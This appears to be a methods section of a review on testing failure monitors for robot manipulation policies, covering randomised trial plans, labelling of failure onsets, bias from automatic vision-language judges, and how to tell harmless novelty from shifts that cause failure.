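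A reasonable compromise is to disturb the scene during a rollout, for example by nudging the lid as the gripper approaches. The policy still chooses every action, but the operator's hand is visible to the camera. In some trials the operator should reach in and touch the table without moving the lid, so that a visible hand doesn't always coincide with a disturbance.

### Fix the reset and randomise the order

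Before each trial, the operator returns the arm to the same starting position, places the objects, sets the condition and compares the live camera image with a saved reference. Marks on the table and a transparent overlay on the screen make placement much more accurate. The operator can correct anything out of place only until the policy starts. Camera exposure and white balance should stay fixed, because automatic settings respond to a new object by changing the whole image.

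Normal trials need the same handling as altered ones. If the operator lifts and twists the rope only in altered trials, the handling itself might change the rope's shape. In normal trials, the operator should therefore lift the rope and put it back without twisting it. The same applies to unscrewing a lid's knob or loosening a camera mount.

Software should randomize the order of the trials. A person choosing the order tends to run all the easy conditions first, or to group the trials of each condition to save time. But gripper pads wear down, motors warm up and daylight changes as the trials go on. If the altered trials all come last, some failures caused by worn pads will be wrongly attributed to the altered condition.

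A good way to randomise trials is to divide them into blocks that each contain every condition, and have software shuffle the order within each block. If the robot breaks down after four blocks, the laboratory still has a balanced test. Each trial also needs a log entry with its condition, block, operator, time and any repeated reset. Without this log, the counts are easy to confuse. In *SAFECAST*, one table lists 32 altered physical rollouts for training π0's monitor, while the breakdown by type of change adds up to 80.

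Selecting rollouts can make sense for training a monitor, but not for testing it. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues rejected training rollouts whose arm path was too close to one they had already kept, and they filled separate quotas of successes and failures. This selection gives the monitor more varied training examples. In a test set, the same selection would hide how often each condition causes failure and remove the repetitive failures that the monitor would meet in practice.

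### How a monitor learns the wrong cue

The most serious mistake in building these episodes is to let the altered trials share an irrelevant feature that the normal trials lack. Suppose a laboratory runs 60 normal trials on Monday and 60 altered trials on Tuesday, when a different lamp is on. The policy fails in 6 of the normal trials and 42 of the altered ones. A monitor that responds only to the lamp, and uses no information about the robot, would raise an alarm in all 60 of Tuesday's trials. It would catch 42 of the 48 failures and raise false alarms in 18 of the 72 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 81%.

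If the laboratory mixed the trials and used the new lamp in a random half of each condition, the same monitor would catch about half the failures and flag about half the successes, so its balanced accuracy would drop to about 50%. A different operator, a moved chair in the background or a freshly cleaned table can have the same effect as the lamp.

Classifiers trained on failed rollouts can learn such a cue from their training data, and monitors that measure novelty may react to it even without training on failures. If the calibration rollouts all come from Monday, the threshold may be too low for Tuesday's images, and successful rollouts will then set off alarms. Neither Römer and colleagues nor Seligmann and colleagues give the order of the trials in their descriptions of the physical tasks, so readers can't rule out such cues.

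Mixing normal and altered trials is the best protection, but it is worth testing whether it worked. For the first-frame check, the engineer takes the opening image of every trial, before the arm moves, and trains a simple classifier to predict a label from it. With only about a hundred images, a pretrained image model with a linear classifier on top is enough. The classifier must make its predictions on images that it did not see in training. The check has several uses:

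- **Finding cues in the background.** The engineer masks the objects that changed on purpose and asks the classifier to tell normal trials from altered ones. It should do no better than chance. If it does better, something else in the image differs. Trials with a new lamp setting or camera angle have to be left out, since those changes affect the whole image.
- **Testing hidden changes.** A lid with a weight underneath should look just like the normal lid. If the classifier can tell them apart, or if the monitor's first score is consistently higher for the weighted lid, there is a cue.
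- **Setting a baseline for the monitor.** Here the classifier predicts failure from the whole image. It may well beat chance, because a distant lid is visible from the start and really does cause failures. But if the monitor's ROC-AUC is no higher than the classifier's, there is no evidence that watching the robot move has helped.

The engineer can shuffle the labels within each block many times, repeating the check after each shuffle, to see what results chance alone could produce in a small sample.

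Results from Römer and colleagues show why the first frame deserves attention. One monitor they tested measures how far the policy's image features are from clusters of features in normal rollouts. In failed rollouts, it raised its first alarm on average after 1% of the maximum length in the rope task, and immediately in the chair-pushing task from Agia, Sinha and colleagues. Those alarms came before the robot could have done much wrong. The monitor's balanced accuracy was no better than chance in the chair task. It reached 65% in the rope task, perhaps because six of the ten failures there came from vertical shifts, which are visible at the start.

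Some cues appear only later in the rollout. Like Gu and colleagues on their real arm, Seligmann and colleagues removed rollout length as a cue by running every episode to its full time limit. They had trained the policies to return to the home position and stay there after finishing. This may introduce another cue, because a robot that has finished stands still while a failing one often keeps moving. The engineer should check how many alarms come after the point when successful rollouts usually finish the task.

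If a monitor was trained on altered rollouts, the test should also hold out whole types of change. A classifier trained on failures under a dim lamp may simply recognise dim images, so its result on other dim-lamp trials is weak evidence of how well it will detect other kinds of failure.

### A plan for 120 trials

The plan below has 36 normal trials and 84 altered ones for the lid task, with the instruction "pick up the lid and place it on the pot". Each type of change comes in a mild version, expected to be harmless, and a strong version, expected to cause failures. That way, a monitor can't do well just by recognising the type of change.

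| Type of change | Mild version | Strong version | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal conditions | | 36 |
| Object | Red lid of the same shape | Wide knob that leaves 10 mm of clearance in the open gripper | 6 + 6 |
| Layout | Lid 1 cm outside the demonstrated area | Lid 6 cm outside it | 6 + 6 |
| Lighting | Lamp at 80% of normal brightness | Lamp at 25% | 6 + 6 |
| Clutter | Soft toy and marker 20 cm from the lid, pot and arm's path | Upturned steel bowl 5 cm from the lid, clear of the arm's path | 6 + 6 |
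| Camera | Turned by 1° | Turned by 6° | 6 + 6 |
| Instruction | "Put the lid on top of the pot" | "Take the round thing with the knob and cover the pot with it" | 6 + 6 |
| Physical property | 50 g weight hidden under the lid | 300 g weight hidden under the lid | 6 + 6 |

The amounts are starting points, and five pilot trials of each strong version, 35 in all, will show which ones need adjusting before the test. The expectations are also guesses, and the laboratory should write them down before the first trial. If the policy keeps failing with the red lid, the expectation that the lid is harmless was wrong.

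The trials run in six blocks of 20, each with six normal trials and one trial of each altered condition. At four minutes per trial, including setup changes, the test takes eight hours, split into three blocks on each of two days. Two operators can alternate blocks so that no condition is tied to one day or one operator. Calibration rollouts are in addition to these 120 trials and should also cover more than one day.

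Suppose the policy fails in 15% of normal trials, 20% of mild ones and 65% of strong ones. The laboratory can expect about 41 failures and 79 successes, with 48 of the successes under altered conditions. A monitor that flags every altered trial and no normal one would get a balanced accuracy of about 63%. If all 84 altered trials were severe enough that 90% of them failed, the same monitor would get 86%. The mild versions account for much of that difference, so they are worth keeping even when time is short.

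The plan would produce only five or six failures under normal conditions, too few to measure how well a monitor detects them, so a laboratory that cares about ordinary failures needs more normal trials or a harder task. Six repeats are also too few to judge a single condition. If the policy fails in three of six trials with the wide knob, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 19% to 81%. The useful comparisons are between the 36 normal, 42 mild and 42 strong trials, or between the types of change, which have 12 trials each. A laboratory mainly interested in one condition, such as the hidden weight, should test fewer types of change and give that condition more of the 120 trials.

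## Labelling failures and the moment they begin

Someone has to label those 120 trials before scoring a monitor on them. An outcome label records whether a rollout succeeded or failed, and an onset label records when a failed rollout began to fail.

Outcome labels are enough to calculate the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate, balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC. They also give the detection time, but only measured from the start of the rollout. An alarm at step 160 of 400 counts as 0.4 whether a lid slipped at step 150 or at step 350. An onset label shows that the alarm came 10 steps after the slip in the first case and 190 steps before it in the second. *SAFE* used onset labels only to analyse alarm timing.

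The two labels sometimes conflict. Suppose the gripper drops the lid at step 120, picks it up again and places it correctly. The rollout is a success, so an alarm at step 130 counts as a false positive, even though an operator might have wanted it. A laboratory could instead count any rollout that contains a mistake as a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues did this for BotFails, one of the datasets in FailBench. BotFails already had anomalies marked frame by frame, and they counted an episode as a failure if it had even one anomalous frame. Either rule can be reasonable, but the same monitor will have a different false-positive rate under each.

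### Write the success criterion first

Before the first trial, the laboratory should write down what counts as success. For the lid task, the criterion might read, "The lid rests flat on the rim of the pot, the gripper has let go of it, and both are still true at step 400." This settles how to label a trial in which the lid is tilted, the gripper is still holding it when time runs out, or the arm places it and then knocks it off.

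The time limit is part of the criterion and can determine many of the outcomes. One FailBench source, PhAIL, contains rollouts of a policy moving items between bins on a real Franka arm. Of the 67 failures that Navasardyan and colleagues drew from it, 61 were timeouts. Some of those might have been successes under a longer limit, so the laboratory should use pilot trials to set the limit and then keep it fixed.

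The criterion should also separate a policy's failures from faults in other parts of the system, such as a camera that disconnects. In RH20T, a large collection of recordings of human-operated robots, operators gave a rating of 0 for a robot fault and 1 for a completed motion that missed its goal. FailBench counts both as failures. In a test of a monitor, it makes more sense to repeat a trial after a hardware fault, but the rule for repeating trials should be written in advance. Otherwise the laboratory could discard the trials in which its monitor did badly.

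Video often doesn't show clearly whether two things are touching. In one FailBench example, grapes seem to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. An extra close-up camera, used only for labelling, helps. The operator can also check contact by hand after each trial, such as by tapping a lid to see whether it rocks, and log the result before resetting the scene.

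### Label without seeing the monitor's scores

An annotator who sees the monitor's score jump at step 150 will look for a mistake at step 150 and will probably find one. The labels then agree with the monitor partly because they came from it. A good procedure is:

1. Remove the monitor's scores, the alarm times and the names of the test conditions from the recordings, and shuffle them. Annotators will still see that a lid is red, but they won't know whether anyone expected the red lid to cause trouble.
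2. Have two people separately label every outcome as success, failure or unclear, using the written criterion and the operator's contact checks.
3. Have both mark the onset in each failed rollout. In successful rollouts, they should mark any point where the robot went wrong and the point where it recovered.
4. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything.
5. Let them settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Keep the original labels, and leave a rollout as unclear if nobody can settle it.

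Raw agreement can mislead when one outcome is much more common. If two annotators each called 95% of rollouts successes at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose both annotators call 38 of the 120 rollouts failures and 72 successes. They disagree on the other ten, of which the first annotator calls six failures and the second calls four. They agree on 91.7% of rollouts, chance agreement is 54%, and kappa is 0.82. For onsets, the laboratory can report the median gap between the two annotators' marks, in steps or seconds. If the marks are typically 30 steps apart, the labels give little support to a claim that one monitor is 10 steps faster than another.

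Removing the unclear rollouts makes the test easier, because rollouts that are hard to label are often hard for a monitor to classify too. Suppose there are 40 failures, 74 successes and 6 unclear rollouts, and the monitor raises an alarm in 32, 8 and 4 of them respectively. Without the unclear rollouts, the true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 11%. If the four unclear rollouts with alarms were successes and the other two were failures, the rates would be 76% and 15%. If the four were failures and the other two were successes, the rates would be 82% and 11%. The laboratory can report all of these figures with one extra line in a table.

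All of this applies only to rollouts that no alarm or operator cut short.

### Where a failure begins depends on the rule

Some failures have an obvious onset, such as a glass breaking, but *SAFE* describes several that don't. A policy may freeze halfway through a task and then either recover or stay stuck. It may also keep missing a grasp until time runs out, with no single attempt that counts as the failure. *SAFE* therefore asked annotators to mark the moment when they would have taken over from the robot. This was usually a few seconds after the robot got stuck, or after it had retried the grasp a few times. If a rollout looked fine throughout and only ran out of time, the annotators marked the onset at the end.

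That last choice makes any alarm in such a rollout look early. On some of the simulated tasks, human annotators placed many of the onset marks at the time limit, so an average lead time over all failures would partly reflect this convention. The annotators also marked only failed rollouts, and someone who knows that a rollout failed may see a wobble as the start of the failure when they would have ignored it in a successful rollout.

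In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) used an earlier point, when the robot first clearly deviated from the task, for example by missing the object, stalling or moving aimlessly. They marked this point by going through simulated rollouts frame by frame. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they also marked the recovery and counted only the steps between the two marks as failing.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2, a vision-language model, to mark when failures began. The prompt asked for the earliest frame that showed either an irreversible mistake or clearly unrecoverable behaviour that the robot was not correcting.

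These rules can give very different results. Suppose the gripper misses the lid's knob at step 120, misses again at steps 180, 240 and 300, and runs out of time at step 400. The monitor raises an alarm at step 200.

| Rule for the onset | Likely onset | Alarm at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First clear deviation | 120 | 80 steps late |
| When a person would take over | About 240 | 40 steps early |
| When the robot can no longer recover | About 300 | 100 steps early |

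Lead times are not comparable between papers that use different rules for marking when a failure begins. The take-over rule is closest to what matters in use for a monitor that calls a person for help. If the monitor has to stop the arm before it breaks something, the laboratory should mark when the physical event happens.

To check GPT-5.2's marks, Park and colleagues showed 76 failed rollouts to four machine-learning researchers. The raters agreed with the mark in 90.7% of the 304 ratings, and all four agreed on 75% of the rollouts. However, they could see GPT-5.2's mark while judging it, and the instructions allowed small offsets. Accepting a plausible mark is much easier than choosing the same frame independently, so the study shows that the marks were reasonable but not how precise they were.

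### How closely FailureSpot's detectors match the onsets

If every step of a failed rollout counts as a failure during training, a detector learns from many steps when the robot was doing nothing wrong. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this without labelling every training rollout by hand. They first trained a small network to predict a rough warning signal, calculated from the size of the policy's planned actions and the disagreement between successive plans. They then added onset labels to the rollouts this network was least certain about, up to 15% of the rollouts from three training tasks.

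The tests used LIBERO-10, with 500 rollouts for each of three policies. The main measure was ROC-AUC for individual timesteps, the probability that a random step from a failing stretch scores higher than a random normal step. The results below are for the seven tasks left out of the detectors' training. MLP and LSTM are both small neural networks, but only the LSTM carries memory from one step to the next.

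| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot, MLP | 90.5% | 85.8% | 63.0% |
| FailureSpot, LSTM | 84.3% | 84.4% | 66.5% |
| SAFE, MLP | 76.6% | 81.9% | 64.7% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 70.0% | 65.2% | 67.7% |

The gain is large for π0, smaller for π0-FAST and absent for OpenVLA, where the best result comes from a detector trained only on outcomes. OpenVLA plans a single action at a time, so its successive plans don't overlap and much of the warning signal is missing. A few onset labels were not enough by themselves, since an MLP trained on the same number of them without the warning signal reached only 61.8% for π0.

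A detector can score well on these percentages just by tracking elapsed time, and they don't measure timing error. For example, if one failed and one successful rollout each last 400 steps and the failure starts at step 200, a score that counts steps gets a timestep ROC-AUC of 83%, because all the failing steps come in the second half. Varied onsets would lower that figure, but it would usually stay well above 50%. Ma and colleagues report no step-counting baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the 90.5% comes from recognising failure.

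The paper compares the average alarm time with the average time of failure onset. At the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, its detector's average alarm came slightly before the average onset. These averages can be close even when individual alarms are far from the onsets. If two failures begin at steps 100 and 300 and their alarms come at steps 300 and 80, the averages are 200 and 190, yet one alarm is 200 steps late and the other is 220 steps early. The paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators and includes no physical trials.

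The timing figures from Park and colleagues have a similar weakness, because early and late alarms cancel out and missed failures don't count. For each detected failure, they subtract the alarm time from the onset time and divide by the rollout's length, then average the results. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, their detector's alarms were early by 1.9% of the rollout on average, while those of SAFE's MLP were late by 27%. A difference that large is probably real, but it is more informative to report the median absolute gap between alarm and onset, the share of failures with an alarm before the onset, and the share with no alarm.

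### Rollout length can give away the outcome

Because LIBERO ends a rollout at success, a score that only counts elapsed steps separates failures from successes perfectly. Many monitor scores grow with time, so they can appear to detect failures for the same reason.

The MLP detector in *SAFE* adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score can only rise. When failures last longer than successes, even a monitor that raises alarms at random will flag a larger share of the failures. With a 0.2% chance of an alarm at each step, it would flag 33% of successes that last 200 steps and 55% of failures that last 400, for a balanced accuracy of 61%.

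*SAFE* cuts every simulated rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one, which brings an elapsed-time score back down to an ROC-AUC of 50%. But the test then leaves out everything after the cut. If the shortest lid rollout ends at step 180 and the lid slips at step 250 in another, the monitor's warning counts only if it comes at least 70 steps before the slip. One unusually fast success among a task's 50 rollouts can also shorten the test for the other 49.

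Their fixed-length rollouts on the physical arm, which ranged from 200 steps for pressing a button to 500 for unfolding a cloth, keep the late failures. A fixed length is therefore the better choice when the laboratory collects its own data. The laboratory also needs to decide whether a success has to last until the end, as in the lid criterion above, and whether an alarm after the robot has finished counts as a false positive. Such an alarm should count as one if the monitor would still be running at that point in normal use.

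In physical recordings, failures can instead be shorter than successes, because operators often stop a hopeless rollout early to save time. This puts any score that accumulates over time at a disadvantage. One can easily check for this by scoring elapsed time as if it were a monitor. If its rollout-level ROC-AUC isn't 50%, the rollout lengths still contain information about the outcome.

### Automatic judges are wrong too often

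A laboratory with thousands of recordings may want a vision-language model to label the outcomes. FailBench is the broadest test of this so far. Navasardyan and colleagues tested thirteen models on its 2,197 attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, so it was wrong about once in four attempts. Gemma-4-31B-it came next with 75%. Newer models may well do better.

The average hides large differences between sources. These are the balanced accuracies on the six sources with natural failures on physical robots:

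| Source | What it contains | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhAIL | Moving items between bins | 89% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail | Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 84% | 79% |
| RoboArena | Mixed tasks from several laboratories | 72% | 70% |
| ArmnetBench | Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | 71% | 78% |
| RH20T | Many skills, with a human operator | 60% | 71% |
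| REASSEMBLE | Assembly on a task board, with a human operator | 60% | 58% |

The models did best when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved, and worst when the outcome depended on contact. No model exceeded 60% on REASSEMBLE, where a part may look inserted without being fully seated. The PhAIL figures are imprecise because only 13 of its 80 attempts succeeded.

Real use is probably harder than FailBench because a laboratory also has to label its borderline rollouts. Several of the benchmark's sources had middle categories such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress", and Navasardyan and colleagues left those attempts out. They also inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any attempts whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous.

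All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they came from, though two of the gaps were tiny. Published accuracy figures can hide this weakness. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy is 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set are failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would score almost as high. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

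The better general models seem to lean the other way, towards calling an attempt a success. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on its way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty in every later frame. Gemma wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. This evidence comes mostly from an informal reading of one model's errors, so the size of the bias is uncertain. But on a source with 30 scripted failures and no successes, Gemini detected only 12 failures in the main test and 17 in a later run with more deterministic settings.

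Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average from 77.3% to 79.7%, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three strongest models gained about two points but reached only 55% on assembly.

For a physical test of 120 rollouts, an automatic judge isn't worth the risk. At two minutes per recording, a person can label all of them in four hours, less time than the robot took to produce them. A judge can still be useful as an extra check, by flagging recordings for people to rewatch. They should also rewatch a random sample of the unflagged recordings, because otherwise they will correct only labels that differ from the judge's.

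### What wrong labels do to a good monitor

Suppose a monitor has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A laboratory runs 1,000 rollouts, half of which fail, and labels them with a judge that mislabels 23% of failures and 23% of successes, independently of the monitor.

Of the 500 rollouts the judge labels as failures, 385 are failures and 115 are successes. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the 385 and 5% of the 115, or about 372 rollouts, so its true-positive rate appears to be 74%. Of the 500 rollouts labelled as successes, 385 are successes and 115 are failures. The monitor raises an alarm in about 129 of them, so its false-positive rate appears to be 26%. The labelling errors make an excellent monitor look mediocre. Even a perfect monitor would appear to have a true-positive rate of only 77% and a false-positive rate of 23%.

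Errors of this kind also shrink the differences between monitors. If failures and successes are equally common and a share e of the labels is wrong, then

apparent balanced accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (real balanced accuracy − 50%)

When e is 23%, the multiplier is 0.54, so a 15-point gap between two monitors shrinks to about 8 points. The laboratory then needs more than three times as many rollouts to detect it.

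Rare failures make the problem much worse. If only 10% of the 1,000 rollouts fail, the judge labels 284 as failures, of which 207 are actually successes. The same monitor's true-positive rate then appears to be 29%. A judge biased towards success mainly inflates the monitor's apparent false-positive rate. If the judge misses 40% of failures but mislabels only 6% of successes, its balanced accuracy is still 77%. With equal numbers of failures and successes, the monitor's true-positive rate would appear to be 87% and its false-positive rate 32%, because its correct alarms on failures the judge missed would count as false alarms.

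Wrong labels, which made a good monitor look worse in the earlier examples, can also make a bad one look better if it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose neither can tell whether the lid is seated. When the lid is slightly off, the monitor stays silent, the judge records a success, and the test counts the monitor's silence as correct. The table uses the same judge as before, which is wrong 23% of the time, and assumes that failures and successes are equally common.

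| Real true-positive and false-positive rates | Monitor's errors | Apparent rates |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | Independent of the judge's | 74% and 26% |
| 95% and 5% | All shared with the judge | 82% and 18% |
| 77% and 23% | Independent of the judge's | 65% and 35% |
| 77% and 23% | Identical to the judge's | 100% and 0% |

The monitor in the last row is wrong almost a quarter of the time, yet it gets a perfect score and beats the much better monitor in the first two rows. Its errors overlap completely with the judge's, which is an extreme case, but partial overlap is likely when the monitor and the judge are both vision-language models. In FailBench, Gemini and Gemma were both wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong, compared with about 14% if their errors were independent. The same problem arises when a laboratory trains a monitor on a judge's labels and then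 tests it with that judge, since the monitor can learn the judge's mistakes.

More rollouts don't fix errors that the judge and the monitor share, because the extra labels are wrong in the same way. The laboratory needs labels from a different kind of evidence, such as a person's contact check or a scale under the pot. If it has too many rollouts to check them all, it can sort them into four groups by whether the alarm went off and whether the judge recorded a success or a failure, then check a random sample from each group by hand. This shows how often the judge is wrong in each group, including the two where the judge and the monitor agree.

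## Separating harmless novelty from shifts that cause failure

A test of failure prediction needs both successful and failed rollouts under both normal and altered conditions. An evaluator can sort the rollouts into these four groups once each one has an outcome label.

| Group | Example | Should a failure monitor raise an alarm? | What a pure novelty detector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal success | The usual lid ends up on the pot | No | Stays silent |
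| Normal failure | The usual lid slips out of the gripper | Yes | Stays silent |
| Out-of-domain success | A red lid ends up on the pot | No | Raises an alarm |
| Out-of-domain failure | The gripper drops a lid with a wide knob | Yes | Raises an alarm |

A novelty detector correctly classifies normal successes and out-of-domain failures, so a test with only those two groups can't distinguish it from a failure predictor.

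### What a missing group hides

Suppose a laboratory runs 50 rollouts under normal conditions, all of which succeed, and 50 under altered conditions. The monitor raises an alarm in every altered rollout and in no normal one, regardless of what the robot does.

If all 50 altered rollouts fail, the monitor's balanced accuracy is 100%. If 25 of them succeed, the monitor still catches every failure but raises false alarms in 25 of the 75 successes. Its balanced accuracy is then 83%, which still looks good. But the monitor flags every altered rollout, whether it succeeds or fails, so its balanced accuracy on those rollouts alone is 50%. The table also shows the results if the laboratory adds ten normal failures.

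| Rollouts in the test | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 normal successes, 50 altered failures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 normal successes, 25 altered successes, 25 altered failures | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| The same, plus 10 normal failures | 71% | 67% | 69% |
| The altered rollouts alone (25 successes, 25 failures) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The normal rollouts alone (50 successes, 10 failures) | 0% | 100% | 50% |

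The monitor cannot predict failure within either condition. It beats 50% in the mixed tests only because altered rollouts fail more often than normal ones. ROC-AUC has the same problem. With 25 altered failures and 75 successes, two-thirds of the failure-success pairs compare an altered failure with a normal success, and any novelty score will rank those correctly.

The evaluator should therefore report the share of rollouts in each of the four groups that triggered an alarm, and calculate balanced accuracy or ROC-AUC separately for normal and altered conditions. A single figure for the whole test can supplement these results but not replace them.

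### How scores differ across the four groups

Römer and colleagues sorted their rollouts into these four groups to test whether several monitor scores could separate failure from novelty. The most informative comparison is between altered successes and normal failures, because a pure novelty score should be higher in the altered successes, while a score that predicts failure should be higher in the normal failures.

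The FIPER monitor uses two scores. The first measures novelty by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the researchers train the other to reproduce its outputs on features from successful normal rollouts. The score is the difference between the two outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar features. The second score measures uncertainty about what to do. The policy generates a batch of action plans, and the monitor calculates their entropy, which is high when the plans are scattered. Plans that cluster around two sensible options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, have low entropy even though they differ.

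On average, FIPER's novelty and entropy scores were both clearly lower in successful runs under altered conditions than in failed runs under normal conditions. The gap was wider for the novelty score than for the two other observation-based scores in the comparison, and wider for the entropy score than for STAC and the other action-based score. In general, action-based scores separated successes from failures less well than observation-based scores.

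The normal failures in this comparison all come from simulation. Based on the reported success rates, there were about 180 of them, only 11 from the block-sorting task. The group averages also cover different mixes of tasks, so differences between tasks could explain some of the gap. The comparison is good evidence that these scores can distinguish failure from novelty in simulation, but it doesn't show whether they can do so on physical robots.

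A gap between average scores also doesn't guarantee useful alarms. The monitor that compares image features with clusters from normal rollouts had an average true-negative rate of only 24% over the five tasks, so it raised false alarms in about three-quarters of successful rollouts. Its balanced accuracy averaged 61%, so its true-positive rate must have been about 98%, close to that of a monitor that always alarms. One possible reason is that the group comparison uses average scores, while a single high score is enough to set off an alarm.

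FIPER reduces false alarms by requiring both of its scores to exceed their thresholds. If a red lid changes the image features but the policy's plans still agree, the monitor raises no alarm. With one type of threshold, this rule gave a true-positive rate of 91% and a true-negative rate of 65%. When either score alone could raise the alarm, the true-positive rate was 100% and the true-negative rate was 5%. The true-negative rates combine successful runs under normal and altered conditions, so they don't show how many of the remaining false alarms came from harmless novelty.

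### Alarms at the first step

The clustering monitor raised alarms almost immediately on the two physical tasks. Its detection times are excellent, but a score at the first step can depend only on the opening scene and the policy's response to it.

Suppose a laboratory runs six rollouts with the lid 6 centimetres outside the demonstrated area. The policy fails in four and succeeds in two, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step in all six. The usual calculation counts four detections with no delay, although the lid may not slip until step 150 in the failed attempts. The monitor is responding to the lid's position, which is the test condition. Because it raises the same alarm in the successful rollouts, its alarms don't show which attempts will fail.

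Such an alarm can still be a useful warning about the lid's position, but it isn't evidence that the monitor can detect a failure as it develops. To test for that ability, the evaluator can count first-step alarms separately in each of the four groups. They can also subtract each rollout's first score from its later scores and recalculate the ROC-AUC within the altered condition. If the ROC-AUC drops to about 50%, the monitor was mostly measuring the opening scene.

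Römer and colleagues put a detection time in brackets whenever the true-positive or true-negative rate was below 0.4, which is a good habit.

### One rollout can't show that a condition is harmful

A failure-causing shift raises the policy's chance of failing, and nobody can measure that chance from one attempt. A robot that drops a lid with a hidden weight might have dropped the normal lid too, and one that places the weighted lid correctly might have been lucky. So the laboratory has to repeat each condition and compare the failure rates.

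Suppose the policy fails in one of ten rollouts with the normal lid and four of ten with the weighted lid. The estimated rates are 10% and 40%, so the weight seems to add 30 percentage points to the failure rate.

The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 2% to 40% with the normal lid and 17% to 69% with the weighted lid. Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval of −8 to +60 points for the difference. The data are therefore compatible with a weight that does no harm and with one that makes the robot fail most of the time. If the five failures were spread at random among the 20 rollouts, at least four would land in the weighted condition about 15% of the time, so chance alone could easily produce such a split.

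With 40 rollouts per condition and the same failure rates, the interval for the difference would run from 11 to 47 points. That would show that the weight is harmful, but the interval would be too wide to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Showing that a condition is harmless is just as hard. If the policy never fails in ten rollouts with a red lid, its failure rate could still be as high as 28%. The laboratory should decide before the test how large an increase would matter, such as 10 percentage points. If the interval for a condition includes increases both below and above that size, the laboratory should label the condition "undecided".

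An evaluator can sort rollouts into the four groups without classifying any conditions, because each rollout has its own outcome. But to claim that the monitor ignores harmless changes, the evaluator needs the policy's failure rates under those changes. It helps to list each condition's failure rate next to its alarm rate. Suppose the policy never fails in ten rollouts with a red lid but fails in four of ten with a weighted lid. If the monitor raises an alarm in nine of the red-lid rollouts and one of the weighted-lid rollouts, it is probably responding to the lid's appearance.

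### Defining out-of-domain by the effect on the task

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) built a detector based on failure rates like these. They count new environments as out-of-domain only if the policy's average cost is higher there than in its training environments. In their grasping task, a successful grasp has a cost of 0 and a failed one has a cost of 1, so the average cost is the failure rate. A new colour that doesn't raise the failure rate doesn't count as out-of-domain, however different the images look.

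Their training method produces an upper bound B on the policy's average cost in environments like those it trained on. The robot then completes n trials in the new environments, with average cost c. The detector declares the environments out-of-domain if

c − B − √(ln(1/d) / (2n)) > 0

Here d is the probability of error that the user accepts because the trials are only a sample. The square root term allows for an unlucky sample, and it shrinks as n grows. The detector can use a similar test to conclude that the new environments are no worse than the old ones. If neither test is conclusive, it returns "unknown".

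For the grasping policy, B was 0.1. The researchers limited the total false-positive rate to 5% and used one percentage point of that for the bound, which leaves 0.04 for d. With ten trials, the square root is about 0.40, so the detector needs at least six failures to raise an alarm. Under those settings, four failures with the weighted lid would not be enough.

Farid and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with a policy trained on simulated mugs. They gradually widened the area in which ten real mugs could lie, and more grasps failed as the area grew. Two versions of the detector flagged the mugs as out-of-domain when the range reached 50 centimetres, but not at 40 centimetres or less. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, both versions raised an alarm after three trials. The team added these grasping tests in an extended version of the original paper. They also flew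 a small drone through physical obstacle courses with different amounts of wind and clutter. In simulated flights, two standard novelty detectors reacted to changes that didn't affect the drone's performance, while the task-driven detectors did not.

The method needs several completed trials in a kitchen to find that a robot shouldn't be working there, so it can't stop the arm before a lid falls. Later researchers still aimed to ignore harmless changes but tried to reach a verdict within a single rollout, so they replaced measured outcomes with scores that only predict them. They also gave up part of the guarantee. FIPER's conformal thresholds can bound the false alarm rate in successful rollouts under normal conditions, but not under altered ones.

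*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) presents a monitor designed to keep irrelevant changes out of its novelty score. The monitor measures novelty in the relationships between pairs of things, such as the gripper and a cup, or the cup and a bowl. Before deployment, a vision-language model compares clips from successful demonstrations and labels which relationships matter more at each stage. The researchers train smaller networks on these labels so the robot can estimate importance without running the large model. The monitor ignores an unusual relationship if its estimated importance is too low, so an unfamiliar box in the background, for example, should have no effect.

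Schneider and colleagues tested this on a physical arm with three tasks and 178 rollouts, of which 135 failed. They varied the positions of objects and put unrelated objects in the background. The importance filter lowered the monitor's false-positive rate from 69.8% to 11.6%, but it also lowered the true-positive rate from 85.9% to 58.5%. It removed 25 of 30 false alarms and 37 of 116 correct ones.

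That reduction in false alarms is large even for a sample of 43 successes. But the results don't separate normal rollouts from altered ones, so some of the false alarms the filter removed may not have come from harmless novelty. The benefit also depended on the task. In pouring, the filter left the false-positive rate at 16.7% and reduced the true-positive rate from 91.7% to 81.3%.

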